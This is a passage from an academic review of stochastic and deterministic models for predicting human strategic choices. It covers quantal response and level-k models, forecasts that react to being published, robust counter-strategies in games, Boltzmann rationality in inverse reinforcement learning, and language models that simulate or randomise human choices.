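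In the 320-cent game, a level-1 row player expects column to play left half the time, so she chooses top, which is worth 180 cents on average, over bottom, which is worth 60. A level-1 column player expects row to play top half the time and is indifferent between left and right. A level-2 column player expects row to choose top and so chooses right. If indifferent column players split evenly, a level-2 row player also chooses top. The same reasoning predicts bottom and left in the 44-cent game.

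A model in which everyone is at level 2 therefore predicts a single choice for each role, and it correctly predicted 88 of the 100 choices in these two games. That is very good for a deterministic model whose only parameter is the level, though it is easy to pick the best level after seeing the data. A level-3 row player, for example, would instead choose bottom in the 320-cent game. In the symmetrical version, the model makes no prediction because everyone is indifferent.

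It is also possible to combine limited reasoning with logit response. Level-1 players then respond with error to random play, and level-2 players respond with error to them. These are the predictions for both models at a precision of 0.05:

| | Observed | Quantal response equilibrium | Level 2 with logit response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, 320-cent game | 96% | 82% | Over 99% |
| Left, 320-cent game | 16% | 22% | 12% |
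| Top, 44-cent game | 8% | 36% | 29% |
| Left, 44-cent game | 80% | 64% | 70% |

The combined model is closer in all four rows, probably because row players underestimated how responsive column players would be to the large prize. But it still predicts far too many choices of top in the 44-cent game.

Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, also found that a model with both levels and logit errors fitted best. In a centipede game, two players take turns either to pass or to end the game by taking the larger share of a sum of money. Using six such games, the researchers compared this model with one that has levels but no errors and with a version of quantal response equilibrium.

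People in the experiment also ended the game later when they had to choose in advance the turn at which they would take than when they decided turn by turn, which standard equilibrium theory can't explain. Levels of reasoning offer an explanation. A random player who decides turn by turn takes at the first opportunity half the time. One who picks at random among four plans (take on the first turn, the second, the third or never) takes then only a quarter of the time. More sophisticated players expect this and wait longer too.

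### Testing the models on thousands of games

Results from a few games can depend on which games the researcher picked. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (2025), Zhu, Peterson and colleagues used a computer to generate 1,208 two-player games in which each player had two actions. Counting each player's side separately gave 2,416 decision problems. Each of 4,673 people recruited online made one choice in each of 20 problems, facing a new opponent every time and seeing no results until the end. This produced 93,460 choices, or about 39 per problem.

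The researchers scored models by completeness, using a model that predicts choices at random as the baseline and a neural network trained on the same data as a stand-in for the best achievable forecast.

| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| Level 1 with logit response and risk aversion | 82% |
| Level 2 with risk aversion and noise that varies with the game | 96% |
| Mixture of levels, with both levels and noise varying with the game | 97% |

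Equilibrium scores low partly because it makes no allowance for error. In a game with a single pure equilibrium, it predicts that everyone will make the same choice. Under squared error, this forecast scores worse than an even split whenever fewer than three-quarters of people choose as predicted. Equilibrium could therefore score badly even if it predicted the more popular action in every game. The jump from 22% to 82% thus reflects both the allowance for error and a better theory of how people reason.

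The next large improvement came from letting a neural network set the precision for each game from its payoffs. The rest of the model still uses the logit formula, so Zhu and colleagues could examine which games made people's choices noisier. People responded less to differences in expected payoff when, for example, finding the equilibrium took more steps of reasoning or the two actions were hard to compare.

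Zhu and colleagues combined these features into an index of complexity and tested it on 500 new games with 1,008 new participants. Choices again responded less to payoffs in games that scored high on the index. People also took longer over these games and felt less certain of their decisions, but the correlations were only 0.23 and 0.24, so the index accounts for about 5% or 6% of the variation in each measure.

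This study provides strong evidence for stochastic models of first-time play, but Zhu and colleagues excluded every game without a pure equilibrium, including matching pennies and the lopsided game. People have the most reason to be unpredictable in those games. Because players saw no results between games, the data also can't show how a person's next move depends on the last one.

The models predict the share of a group that will choose each action, so even a model with 97% completeness can't show whether individuals randomise.

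### Can quantal response equilibrium fit anything?

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that if researchers are free to choose the distribution of the payoff disturbances, quantal response equilibrium can exactly match any observed frequencies in any game, provided every action has some chance of being chosen. This remains true even if the disturbances must average zero and be independent across actions.

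A good fit in a single game means little unless the researcher restricted the errors beforehand. In an example adapted from Goeree and colleagues, option A pays 1 and option B pays 2. B's payoff has no disturbance, while A's goes up by 2 with probability 0.9 and down by 18 with probability 0.1, which averages zero. A person who picks the higher total then chooses A 90% of the time, although B pays twice as much. By changing the probabilities, a researcher could produce any other frequency.

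Defenders of the model reply that researchers do restrict the disturbances in practice. Almost every application assumes that the disturbances for all actions are independent draws from the same distribution, and under that assumption a player cannot choose the worse of two options more than half the time. In *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) instead put conditions directly on behaviour. Better actions must be more likely than worse ones, and an action must become more likely if its expected payoff rises while the payoffs of the other actions stay the same.

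In the 320-cent game, the first condition alone rules out most outcomes. If row players chose top less than half the time, column players would do better with left and would choose it more than half the time. But then row players would do better with top and would choose it more than half the time, which is a contradiction. So row players must choose top at least half the time, and similar reasoning shows that column players must choose left between 12.5% and 50% of the time. The permitted outcomes cover only 19% of all possible combinations, and the observed one (96% top and 16% left) is among them.

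Logit errors with a single precision are much more restrictive, since they allow only the combinations on one curve, and they fit worse. Matching both observed frequencies in the 320-cent game exactly would require a precision for row players about six times that for column players. Haile and colleagues mention that McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber found the same problem in similar games and proposed a separate precision for each player. This improves the fit but weakens the test.

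A more demanding test is to keep the precision fixed and change the game. Goeree and colleagues give an encouraging example in which the precision, λ, is 0.4 in both games. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, the model predicts 22% cooperation, and the observed rate was 20–25%. In a coordination game whose players each prefer a different outcome, the model predicts they will choose their less preferred action about 39% of the time, while the mixed equilibrium predicts 25%. The observed rate was 37%.

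These are only two games, and Goeree and colleagues warn that the best precision for one experiment may not suit another. Haile and colleagues say that researchers usually estimate a new precision for each version of a game, and cite a study in which a fixed distribution of errors predicted poorly across games. Zhu and colleagues' results from a much larger collection of games confirm that one level of noise doesn't suit them all, and suggest predicting the noise from features of the game instead of fitting it afterwards.

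### Does the noise hide a missing cause?

A precision parameter can absorb the effects of anything the core leaves out, such as spite, fairness or a misunderstanding of the rules. In one of Goeree and Holt's games, the first player could make a choice that reduced the second player's earnings, and the second player could then pay to punish the first. When punishment cost 40 cents, 88% of first players made that choice and none were punished. When it cost 2 cents, about two-thirds of the 25 first players made that choice, and about half of those were punished.

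Logit response explains this well. With a precision of 0.05, it predicts that second players who can punish at a cost of 2 cents will do so 48% of the time, and about half of them did. But anger would explain this too, because revenge is more tempting when it costs less.

One can separate the two explanations by keeping the cost of the supposed error the same and changing the possible motive. In another of the games, punishment also cost 2 cents, but the first player's choice had helped the second player, and punishment was less common. Logit response predicts the same rate in both games, so Goeree and Holt suggest that some of the punishment was a reaction to losing money.

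Adding the missing cause doesn't always help much. Alempaki and colleagues used each student's ranking of the outcomes, which included the opponent's earnings, to allow for concerns about fairness, but the share of best responses rose only from 54% to 57%. It rose from 54% to 61% among students who disliked unequal outcomes, so the rankings did measure something that mattered to them. Allowing for risk aversion made little systematic difference. Students who had the preparation also made no more sophisticated choices than 94 students who played the same games without it. Alempaki and colleagues think some of the remaining errors may come from imprecision in people's judgements that can't be removed.

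## What changes when the predictor is also a player?

Tagiew limited his models to spectators because opponents respond once a predictor acts on the predictions. Someone who plays by a model that predicts recorded games well can therefore still lose money.

### Someone who wants to prove the predictor wrong

The philosopher Michael Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that in some situations nobody can predict a person's choice, however much they know. He imagined a chooser who cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which option they take. The chooser knows what information the predictor has and has time to work out what it implies. If it implies that the chooser will show heads, the chooser works this out and shows tails. So the information implies either a false prediction or none.

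People can defy a prediction they have heard. Scriven's predictor can't prevent this by keeping the prediction secret, because the chooser works it out anyway. The chooser could toss a coin instead, but a guesser would then be right half the time, whereas a chooser who works out the prediction can defy it every time.

The argument fails if the predictor knows something the chooser doesn't suspect. Scriven advises a predictor with such a secret to save it until there is a lot to gain, because using it may reveal it.

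To show that people can defy predictions, he describes a test in which someone repeatedly guesses aloud whether he will turn his head left or right, and he does the opposite. Each guess has an even chance of matching what an all-knowing psychologist would have predicted. After ten guesses, the chance that none of them matched is less than one in a thousand. But the test shows only that he can respond to a prediction he hears, and reconstructing an unspoken one is much harder.

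In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson (1966) found that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes the predictor and the chooser can both have enough computing time. The predictor needs enough to finish the prediction, since otherwise the failure shows only that this predictor was too slow. The chooser needs enough to duplicate the prediction. But how much time each needs depends on how much the other uses. Suppose each can finish only by working through all of the other's calculation and then taking one more step. If the predictor has time for 1,000 steps and the chooser for 900, only the predictor finishes, and the prediction succeeds. If the numbers are reversed, the chooser escapes prediction. They can't both finish, because each would need time for more steps than the other.

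Lewis and Richardson see no reason to think that the predictor and the chooser can both finish their calculations. Without that premise, any chooser can be predicted by someone with enough computing time, and any predictor can be evaded by some chooser. If the chooser waits until it has duplicated the predictor's calculation, however long that takes, and the predictor can wait too, the two calculations may never end. Where Scriven concluded that prediction is impossible, they conclude that the side with more computing time wins, which seems right for poker players as well as for machines.

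### Defiance and determinism

A one-line program can do what Scriven's chooser does by taking a forecast of heads or tails and showing the opposite. The program is deterministic, and a bystander who sees the forecast can predict its output every time. The forecaster can't, because the forecast is an input to the program and either forecast produces the other result.

Scriven thought his argument was compatible with determinism if determinism means that exact laws govern what people do, so that one could in principle explain any choice afterwards. He rejected the stronger idea that determinism makes every choice predictable. Takács argues that the paradox shows that scientific determinism is self-contradictory. The two disagree mainly about how to define determinism, since the one-line program is consistent with exact laws.

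Scriven also claimed that the chooser can defy a forecast of probabilities. If the chooser is predicted to pick from some group of options r% of the time, they can do so (100 − r)% of the time instead. This method fails when r is 50, although the chooser could still use a different percentage. But a player of matching pennies who only wants to avoid losing has no reason to depart from a published forecast of "heads half the time, with no pattern". A forecast of probabilities can therefore stay true after publication in a game where any forecast of a single move would be self-defeating.

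### Published forecasts that come true

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people react to them. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon in the same year, replied that a forecaster can allow for the reaction. In the notation of Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, if P is the published forecast of a price and p the price that results, then

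p = R(P)

and a correct forecast is one for which R(P) = P. For example, suppose farmers plant more wheat when they expect a high price, which brings the price down, so that p = 12 − 0.5P. A forecast of $10 leads to a price of $7, and a forecast of $6 leads to $9. A forecast of $8 leads to exactly $8.

Grunberg and Modigliani proved that a correct forecast exists if R is continuous (has no jumps) and prices stay within fixed limits. At the lowest possible forecast, the resulting price can't be lower than the forecast, and at the highest it can't be higher. The curve of R therefore starts on or above the line p = P and ends on or below it. Because the curve has no jumps, it must meet the line somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct.

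Palacio-Vera points out that to find the correct forecast, the forecaster must know the whole function R, including how many people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of an entire economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless the forecast is based on a very narrow class of data.

Scriven objected that continuity can also fail. Suppose a candidate would get 52% of the vote, but 4% of voters desert any candidate who is forecast to win. No forecast can then be right, because a forecast above 50% produces a result of 48%, and a forecast of 50% or less produces 52%.

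*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that randomised forecasts can get around such jumps, at least on average. In the election example, the forecaster could announce 49.9% or 50.1% with equal probability. Over many such elections, both the forecasts and the results would average 50%, but the forecaster would name the wrong winner every time. Perdomo proves that, however people react, a forecaster can efficiently find forecasts that match outcomes on average, even within many groups of cases at once. He also proves that these forecasts may explain none of the variation in outcomes. Suppose a bank will fail with whatever probability a famous forecaster announces. A forecast of 0% would be right every time. A forecast of 50% would also be perfectly accurate as a probability, but it wouldn't help anyone predict whether the bank will fail.

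A quantal response equilibrium is also a self-fulfilling forecast. If all players believe it, their error-prone responses reproduce its probabilities. Under logit response, every game has such a forecast because choice probabilities change gradually as beliefs change, whereas a strict best response jumps from one action to another.

### Rational players who can't learn to predict each other

Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster already knows how people respond, but players usually have to learn this about their opponents. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) describes games in which they can't. In one example, two people play matching pennies once a day, and the loser buys the winner an ice cream, a milkshake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on which sides the coins show. Both players' tastes are fixed, and each player knows only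 their own.

In matching pennies, one player always wants to change if both moves are certain, so the two can predict each other well only if at least one of them mixes. But a rational player mixes only when exactly indifferent between heads and tails. Suppose the first ten days lead B to predict that A will show heads with probability 0.127. B is then indifferent only if how much she likes each of the four treats satisfies one exact equation. Ten days of play have only finitely many possible histories, each leading to one prediction, while her tastes can take any value in a continuous range, so the probability of an exact match is zero. The same is true of A, so both choose a definite move every day, and at least one of them is predicting badly.

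This argument covers players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young's theorem extends it to players who plan ahead and use any method of learning from observed moves, as long as uncertainty about tastes is small. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict, meaning that the average squared gap between predicted and actual probabilities doesn't shrink to zero.

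A spectator may still see regularities. If both players use fictitious play, each choosing the best response to the opponent's past frequencies, their long-run frequencies in games like matching pennies approach the mixed equilibrium. The spectator could then forecast the share of heads over a year, even though the players keep mispredicting each other from day to day.

The theorem depends on perfect rationality, which requires a player who gains a thousandth of a cent more from heads to show heads every time. Under logit response, the same player would show heads about half the time, and an opponent who forecast a probability of one half would be nearly right. Small errors can therefore make a player's probabilities easier to predict.

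### What a prediction is worth

People aren't perfectly rational, so a player can often predict them a little better than chance. Take rock-paper-scissors with 1 point for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Suppose a model predicts rock, and the opponent plays it with probability 0.43 and the other moves with probability 0.285 each, which is about how well Tagiew's one-line rule did. Playing paper earns an average of

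0.43 − 0.285 = 0.145

points a round. But an opponent who foresees the paper plays scissors and wins every round, so one foreseen round cancels the average gain from about seven others. If the opponent foresees the counter in more than about 13% of rounds, always countering loses money.

A more cautious player could counter the prediction a fraction q of the time and otherwise choose each move with equal probability. Choosing equally earns zero on average against any strategy, so this player gains 0.145q a round if the prediction holds and loses q a round if the opponent knows the strategy. With q = 0.2, the gain is 0.029 and the worst loss is 0.2. Both amounts are proportional to q, so lowering it reduces the possible loss but can't make a negative expected payoff positive. A lower q may also keep the opponent from noticing the strategy. At q = 0.2, the player chooses paper 47% of the time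 when the model predicts rock, which is much harder to spot than paper every time.

### How people fare against programs that adapt

In *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) had 52 students each play 300 rounds for money against a program they knew to be an AI. The program combined several predictors, each using a different number of earlier rounds, and followed whichever had scored best recently. It beat more than 95% of the students. On average it won about 37 more rounds than it lost, or 0.12 a round, which is close to the 0.145 in the example. One student lost 198 rounds and won 47. Any student could have broken even on average by rolling a die to choose each move.

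For the 11 students who faced the largest version, the predictor that used four earlier rounds would have scored an average of 48 against the moves they made, compared with 36 for the whole program. But the students were responding to the whole program, so the 48 doesn't show how well that predictor would have done if they had played against it alone. The researchers could also identify it as the best of the ten only afterwards.

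*Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents* describes a similar test in which adults played 300 rounds against one of eight programs. Each program exploited a different regularity in the person's moves. To stop losing, people had to recognise that regularity and break it, but as the title indicates, they failed to do so.

People do much better against some other programs. *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence* (Shachat and Swarthout, 2008) reviews experiments in which people played against fictitious play, a program that picks the single best move against the frequencies of its opponent's past moves. In a 1967 study by David Messick, people earned substantially more than the equilibrium payoff, and more still when the program used only the last five rounds. The frequencies change slowly, so fictitious play tends to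 repeat itself, and people can exploit the repetition.

Shachat and Swarthout's own experiments used two programs that turned their estimates into probabilities of choosing each action. Both were standard models of how people learn in games, with parameters fitted to data from people playing each other. The programs detected lopsided play better than people did, but responded too weakly to profit from it. When one student took the safe option every time, the program gave the best reply in only about 70% of rounds. In six comparisons, the programs never earned significantly more than people in the same role, and in two they earned significantly less.

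The noise that helped these models describe people also made them play poorly. In the pursuit game, one program's noise pulled its choices towards an even split, and the program earned less than it could have guaranteed by ignoring its opponent and playing the equilibrium mix. A program can use such a model to predict its opponent without copying the model's noise when choosing a reply.

People also respond more decisively once they notice a bias. In a 1962 experiment by Bernhardt Lieberman, described by Shachat and Swarthout, the experimenter stopped playing the equilibrium mix halfway through 200 rounds without telling the players. They gave the best response about 20% of the time at first and about 70% by the end. In Shachat and Swarthout's own study, people began to exploit a computer only when its mix was more than 15% away from equilibrium. A player who only slightly favours a counter-move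 may therefore go unnoticed for a long time.

### Limiting the worst loss

The exploitability of a strategy is the amount a best-responding opponent can win against it beyond the value of the game. In rock-paper-scissors it is 0 for equal play and 1 for always playing paper. A player who wants to keep it below some limit can do better than mixing equal play with the counter. If the model predicts rock, scissors are the worst reply, so the extra probability for paper should come from scissors alone:

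| Strategy when the model predicts rock | Average gain if it is right | Average loss if the opponent knows the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Each move equally often | 0 | 0 |
| Counter a third of the time, otherwise play equally | 0.048 | 0.333 |
| Paper two-thirds, rock one-third, no scissors | 0.097 | 0.333 |
| Always paper | 0.145 | 1 |

The third strategy gains twice as much as the second for the same worst loss. Restricted Nash response, a method Johanson and colleagues introduced in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007), produces this strategy over a wide range of confidence in the model. The player assumes that the opponent follows the model with some probability c and otherwise chooses freely, knowing the player's strategy, and then finds the equilibrium of this modified game. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes the modified game as beginning with a chance move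 that only the opponent sees.

In the example, the method gives equal play if c is below about 78%, the third strategy if c is between 78% and 93%, and always playing paper if c is higher. A modest edge is therefore worth using only when confidence is high. Johanson and colleagues applied the method to two-player Texas hold'em. Their strategies were much harder to exploit than ordinary best responses to a model of the opponent, but still took advantage of the opponent's suspected habits.

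Poker leaves more room for this than rock-paper-scissors, because players make many different decisions and can depart from equilibrium where they lose least by doing so. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) studied Leduc hold'em, a very small poker game. Against one opponent that strayed slightly from equilibrium in many situations, a restricted response with c = 0.5 gained 46% as much as the best response and was only 6% as exploitable.

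Li and Huang's program goes further and calculates the worst-case loss of every complete strategy before using it, rejecting any that exceeds a fixed limit. If its model of the opponent is wrong, the program may miss a profit, but its expected loss stays within the limit. A simple mixture of equilibrium play and best response, based on the same model, had an exploitability of 2.04, compared with 0.15 for their method. The limit applies to average losses, so the program can still lose more during a run of bad cards. The exact calculation is feasible only in games small enough for a computer to search completely.

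A player must also decide how long to trust a counter that has worked so far. Lyu and Xu (2026), in *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent*, consider someone who tests a strategy in practice games before choosing whether to use it in a game that counts. One opponent might keep a weakness forever, while another repairs it after exactly 100 games. The first 100 results look the same against both, so even a long series of wins can't show that the strategy will work next time.

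Lyu and Xu prove that the player's decision to stop practising must depend on private randomness. If it depended only on the results, which both sides see, the opponent could work out when practice would end and repair the weakness just in time. In their method, the player draws a secret number at the start and stops when the accumulated evidence reaches it. This requires more practice. Halving the accepted risk of choosing a strategy that has stopped working doubles the number of games required, whereas against an opponent known never to adapt, it would add only a fixed number. Their guarantee assumes that a repaired weakness stays repaired while the player keeps using the same strategy, and that the opponent doesn't learn so fast that the advantage disappears before the player can confirm it.

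## When should an artificial agent use a stochastic model of people?

Wrong forecasts matter more to an agent that acts on them than to a spectator, because the agent's mistakes have consequences, some much worse than others. Tagiew would use stochastic models only where removing the uncertainty is impossible or would take too many resources, and he notes that researchers use these models especially for artificial players. His condition holds for most agents that have to act, partly because an agent needs probabilities to check it.

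### The same guess, different actions

Suppose a household robot finds a sheet of paper on the floor, and throwing away something the owner wanted would annoy the owner 100 times as much as being asked about it. If there is a 10% chance that the owner wants the paper, the expected annoyance from throwing it away is 10 times that from asking, so the robot should ask. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected annoyance is only a tenth of that from asking, so the robot should throw the paper away without asking. The best single guess in both cases is that the paper is rubbish. A robot with a deterministic model would treat that guess as certain, so it would never ask and could not work out whether asking was worthwhile.

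The gift experiment that Tagiew and Ignatov reanalysed shows the same problem with real choices. Suppose an artificial agent takes the role of the player who can give £1.60 to a follower. These are the replies of the 28 people who moved first among the followers in the sequential version, with two decisions each per row:

| | Nothing | £1 | £2 | £3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **After receiving a gift** | 26 | 12 | 9 | 9 | £1.02 |
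| **After receiving no gift** | 42 | 12 | 2 | 0 | £0.29 |

In the deterministic model of this game, which Tagiew and Ignatov call trivial, followers give something back if they received a gift and nothing otherwise. Followers who gave something back after a gift gave £1.90 on average. An agent that used this model and assumed a return of £1.90 would make the gift, expecting a profit of 30p. It would actually lose 58p on average, whereas keeping the money would have earned it 29p.

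A rule that predicts one of the four exact amounts leads the agent to a better choice in this case. The rule predicts "nothing", the most common reply in both rows, so the agent keeps its money. But the agent would also keep its money if a gift cost only 50p, even though giving would then earn 52p on average if followers still behaved as in the table.

In the bargaining game Colored Trails, Tagiew's algorithms predicted replies more accurately than a stochastic model did. But that model came from work on agents that adapt to people, and he reports that such models did better at adapting than standard game-theoretic algorithms.

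### Guessing what somebody wants

An agent that assists people often has to infer their goals from their actions. Suppose a person in an office building is walking either to the exit (goal A) or to the canteen (goal B), and an agent has to hold the right lift for them. Based on past days, the agent assigns a probability of 0.9 to A and 0.1 to B. The person then turns left at a junction. Turning left has a payoff 1 unit lower than turning right for someone heading to the exit, and 1 unit higher for someone heading to the canteen.

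An agent may be trying to infer whether a person is heading for the exit or the canteen. If it assumes that people always choose perfectly, and the exit is to the right, a single left turn reduces the probability of the exit to zero. Later steps can't raise it, because each update multiplies the existing probability. If the person then takes a step that is wrong for the canteen, the agent has ruled out both goals and can't update at all.

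Under logit response with a precision of 2, a person heading for the exit turns left with probability 0.119, and one heading for the canteen with probability 0.881. By Bayes' rule,

p(A | left) = (0.9 × 0.119) / (0.9 × 0.119 + 0.1 × 0.881) ≈ 0.55

The agent now has serious doubts about the exit but hasn't ruled it out. If the next turn favours the exit by the same amount, the probability returns to 0.9.

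How much the agent should learn from one turn depends on how reliable it thinks people are:

| Assumed precision | Probability of A after the left turn |
|---|---|
| 0 (people move at random) | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.06 |
| Perfect choice | 0 |

A constant rate of trembles would also keep the probability of A above zero, but logit response has the advantage that a large detour counts as stronger evidence than a small one. If left were 3 units worse for the exit and 3 units better for the canteen, the probability of A would fall to 0.02.

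### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Researchers call the assumption behind this calculation noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality, after a physics formula with the same form. It became popular in inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a person's reward function (a score for how good each situation is for them) from their behaviour. Early methods searched for a reward function that made the observed behaviour optimal. But a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, and if people make mistakes, there may be no reward function that makes their behaviour clearly better than the alternatives.

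In 2007, two research groups applied the logit formula to each action in turn, as in the office example. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to whole plans instead:

p(route) ∝ e^(reward of the route)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and better routes are exponentially more likely.

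The two versions can assign different probabilities to the same route. Suppose three equally good routes connect two places. Two roads leave the start; one goes all the way, and the other later forks into two. A model that randomises at each junction gives the first road a probability of one half and each branch of the fork one quarter. Ziebart and colleagues' model gives each route one third. In the junction-by-junction model, a route's probability can also change on the return trip, because the junctions come in a different order, and the best route is not always the most probable.

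They tested their model on 25 taxi drivers, whose cabs recorded over 100,000 miles of travel in 12 weeks. Each model learned what the drivers cared about (such as road types, speeds and turns) from a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points.

| Model | Average share of the route predicted | Trips at least 90% predicted |
|---|---|---|
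| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Non-probabilistic learning method | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Logit response at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Logit response over whole routes | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The last two models are similarly accurate when each predicts a single route. They differ much more in the probability they give to the routes drivers actually took. If the reported logarithms are natural, the whole-route model gave the actual route on a typical trip almost three times as much probability as the other model did.

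The same model can predict where a driver is going. For each destination, it multiplies the prior probability by the share of routes there, weighted by how good they are, that begin as this one did. In one example, a driver heads west, which would be a very inefficient way to reach any of three destinations in the east. The model splits nearly all the probability between the other two destinations, mainly according to how common each is.

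### Mistakes that repeat

Boltzmann rationality assumes that a person's mistakes are independent of each other. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) object that people make systematic errors because they forget, plan only a little way ahead and hold false beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann credit earlier work by Owain Evans and colleagues with showing that an agent will draw the wrong conclusion if it treats repeated mistakes as noise.

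Suppose the person in the office wants to reach the exit every evening but always turns left because they wrongly believe the door on the right is locked. The agent, with its precision of 2, watches every evening and assumes that the goal stays the same. The probability it assigns to the exit being the goal falls from 0.9 to 0.55 after one evening, 0.14 after two, 0.02 after three and 0.0004 after five. The agent becomes surer of the wrong goal because the person makes the same mistake every evening. If the mistakes were random, as the agent assumes, the person would turn right on most evenings and more data would correct the error.

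One remedy is for the agent to include the mistake among its hypotheses. It could consider that the person wants the exit but thinks the door is locked. Such a person would turn left as reliably as one who wants the canteen, so the agent can't distinguish the two from left turns alone, but it could by observing what the person does on an evening when the door stands open. Evans and colleagues did something similar by inferring people's preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning.

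Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this approach can't work without assumptions from outside the data. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which is whatever turns that reward into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Three examples fit every person:

- someone who wants nothing and simply behaves this way
- someone whose only reward is for doing exactly what they do
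- someone who wants the opposite and always picks the worst option.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because these are among the simplest available. The realistic account of a person, with biases and goals, is more complicated, and reversing both the goals and the planner gives an account about as complex as the realistic one.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows exactly how the person will act in every situation, and that this behaviour is deterministic. So even a perfect deterministic model of someone's choices would not be enough to infer what they want. The agent also has to assume something about how choices relate to goals. One such assumption is Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better options more often than worse ones. This rules out the possibility that a person consistently acts against their own goals, but it is much less safe to use it to assume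 that all mistakes are independent.

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) keeps the idea that better behaviour is more likely, but its model samples a way of behaving once per person instead of sampling each action separately. The agent assumes that each person behaves consistently, possibly with consistent mistakes, and learns how they behave by watching them. After seeing someone turn left, it expects them to turn left again. In Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook together, the model predicted human behaviour about as well as models trained to imitate human players, and needed far less human data.

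Whether a stochastic or deterministic model fits better depends on how consistent people's mistakes are. In Wang and Wilson's slot-machine experiment, most of the unexplained variation did not repeat when the same problem came up again. More of the variation would probably repeat in a kitchen or an office, where people have habits and beliefs about the layout.

### Copying people

Some agents imitate people instead of assisting them, for example as practice partners or as stand-ins in a simulated experiment. For these agents, making the most likely choice can be a mistake even when it gives the best accuracy.

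Suppose that in any chess position, club players choose the best move 60% of the time and each of the same four mistakes 10% of the time. A program that always plays the likeliest move matches a human's move 60% of the time. One that chooses moves at random with the players' probabilities matches only 40% of the time (0.6² + 4 × 0.1²). But the first program never makes a mistake and would beat all the players it imitates, while the second makes mistakes as often as they do. In a simulation of the gift experiment, followers who always gave the likeliest reply would never give anything back.

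In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) trained chess networks called Maia on millions of online games, with a separate network for each band of playing strength. A Maia network gives a probability to every legal move. The move with the highest probability matched the human's move about half the time, more often than the moves of strong chess engines did. Whether Maia also plays like a human depends on how one chooses moves from its probabilities.

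Centaur extends this approach from chess to psychology in general. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) further trained an open language model from Meta on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 experiments. In nearly every experiment, Centaur gave higher probabilities than specialised psychological models did to the choices of people who weren't in its training data.

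An agent can also simulate people by giving an ordinary language model suitable instructions. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, started with a game in which two players each request an amount between 11 and 20, and a player gets a bonus for requesting exactly one less than the other. They instructed copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o to reason different numbers of steps ahead, as in a level-k model, and looked for the mixture of instructions that best matched fewer than 200 human choices. They then tested this mixture against the choices of 4,500 people in 1,500 games, drawn at random from 883,320 new ones. On average, the mixture gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o without special instructions did, and 1.38 times as much as equilibrium did.

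The choice of instructions matters a lot. Manning and Horton also tried personality types and historical figures, and sometimes found a mixture that matched people in one version of the original game but failed in others. An instruction such as "offer between $6 and $9 at random" could reproduce people's offers perfectly when they share $20, but it makes no sense when they have only $5.

A simulated group can also match people's choices for the wrong reason. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) gave the lopsided game from Goeree and Holt's experiment to six language models, three of them commercial (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). When row players could win the large prize, the models, if allowed to reason first, chose top in 95% to 99.7% of replies, compared with 96% of people. In the symmetrical version, they chose top about half the time, as people did. But the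 commercial models picked whichever action the question listed first in at least 348 of 360 replies, and Foster had listed each action first equally often. If top had always been listed first, these models would have chosen it nearly every time.

Language models can resemble people in one respect and differ from them in another. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) had six older language models play a version of rock-paper-scissors. The next move clearly depended on the last result in half of the models' runs, as it did for 36 of the 90 people. But against a programmed opponent that changed its gesture after winning and repeated it after losing, people won an average of 6.4 more rounds than they lost, while the language models lost 6.4 more than they won. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues' programs for newer language models also differed from their program for people, so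 it is risky for an agent to practise against language models in place of people without human data to check them.

### Language models as dice

A language model can be bad at making random choices, even though it writes by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and letting software draw one at random. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, asked six models for a random number 75,600 times, in seven languages and with different amounts of randomness in the draw. For numbers from 1 to 10, the most common answer was 7 in nearly every case, and three of the models gave it about 80% of the time. For numbers from 1 to 5, the most common answer was usually 3.

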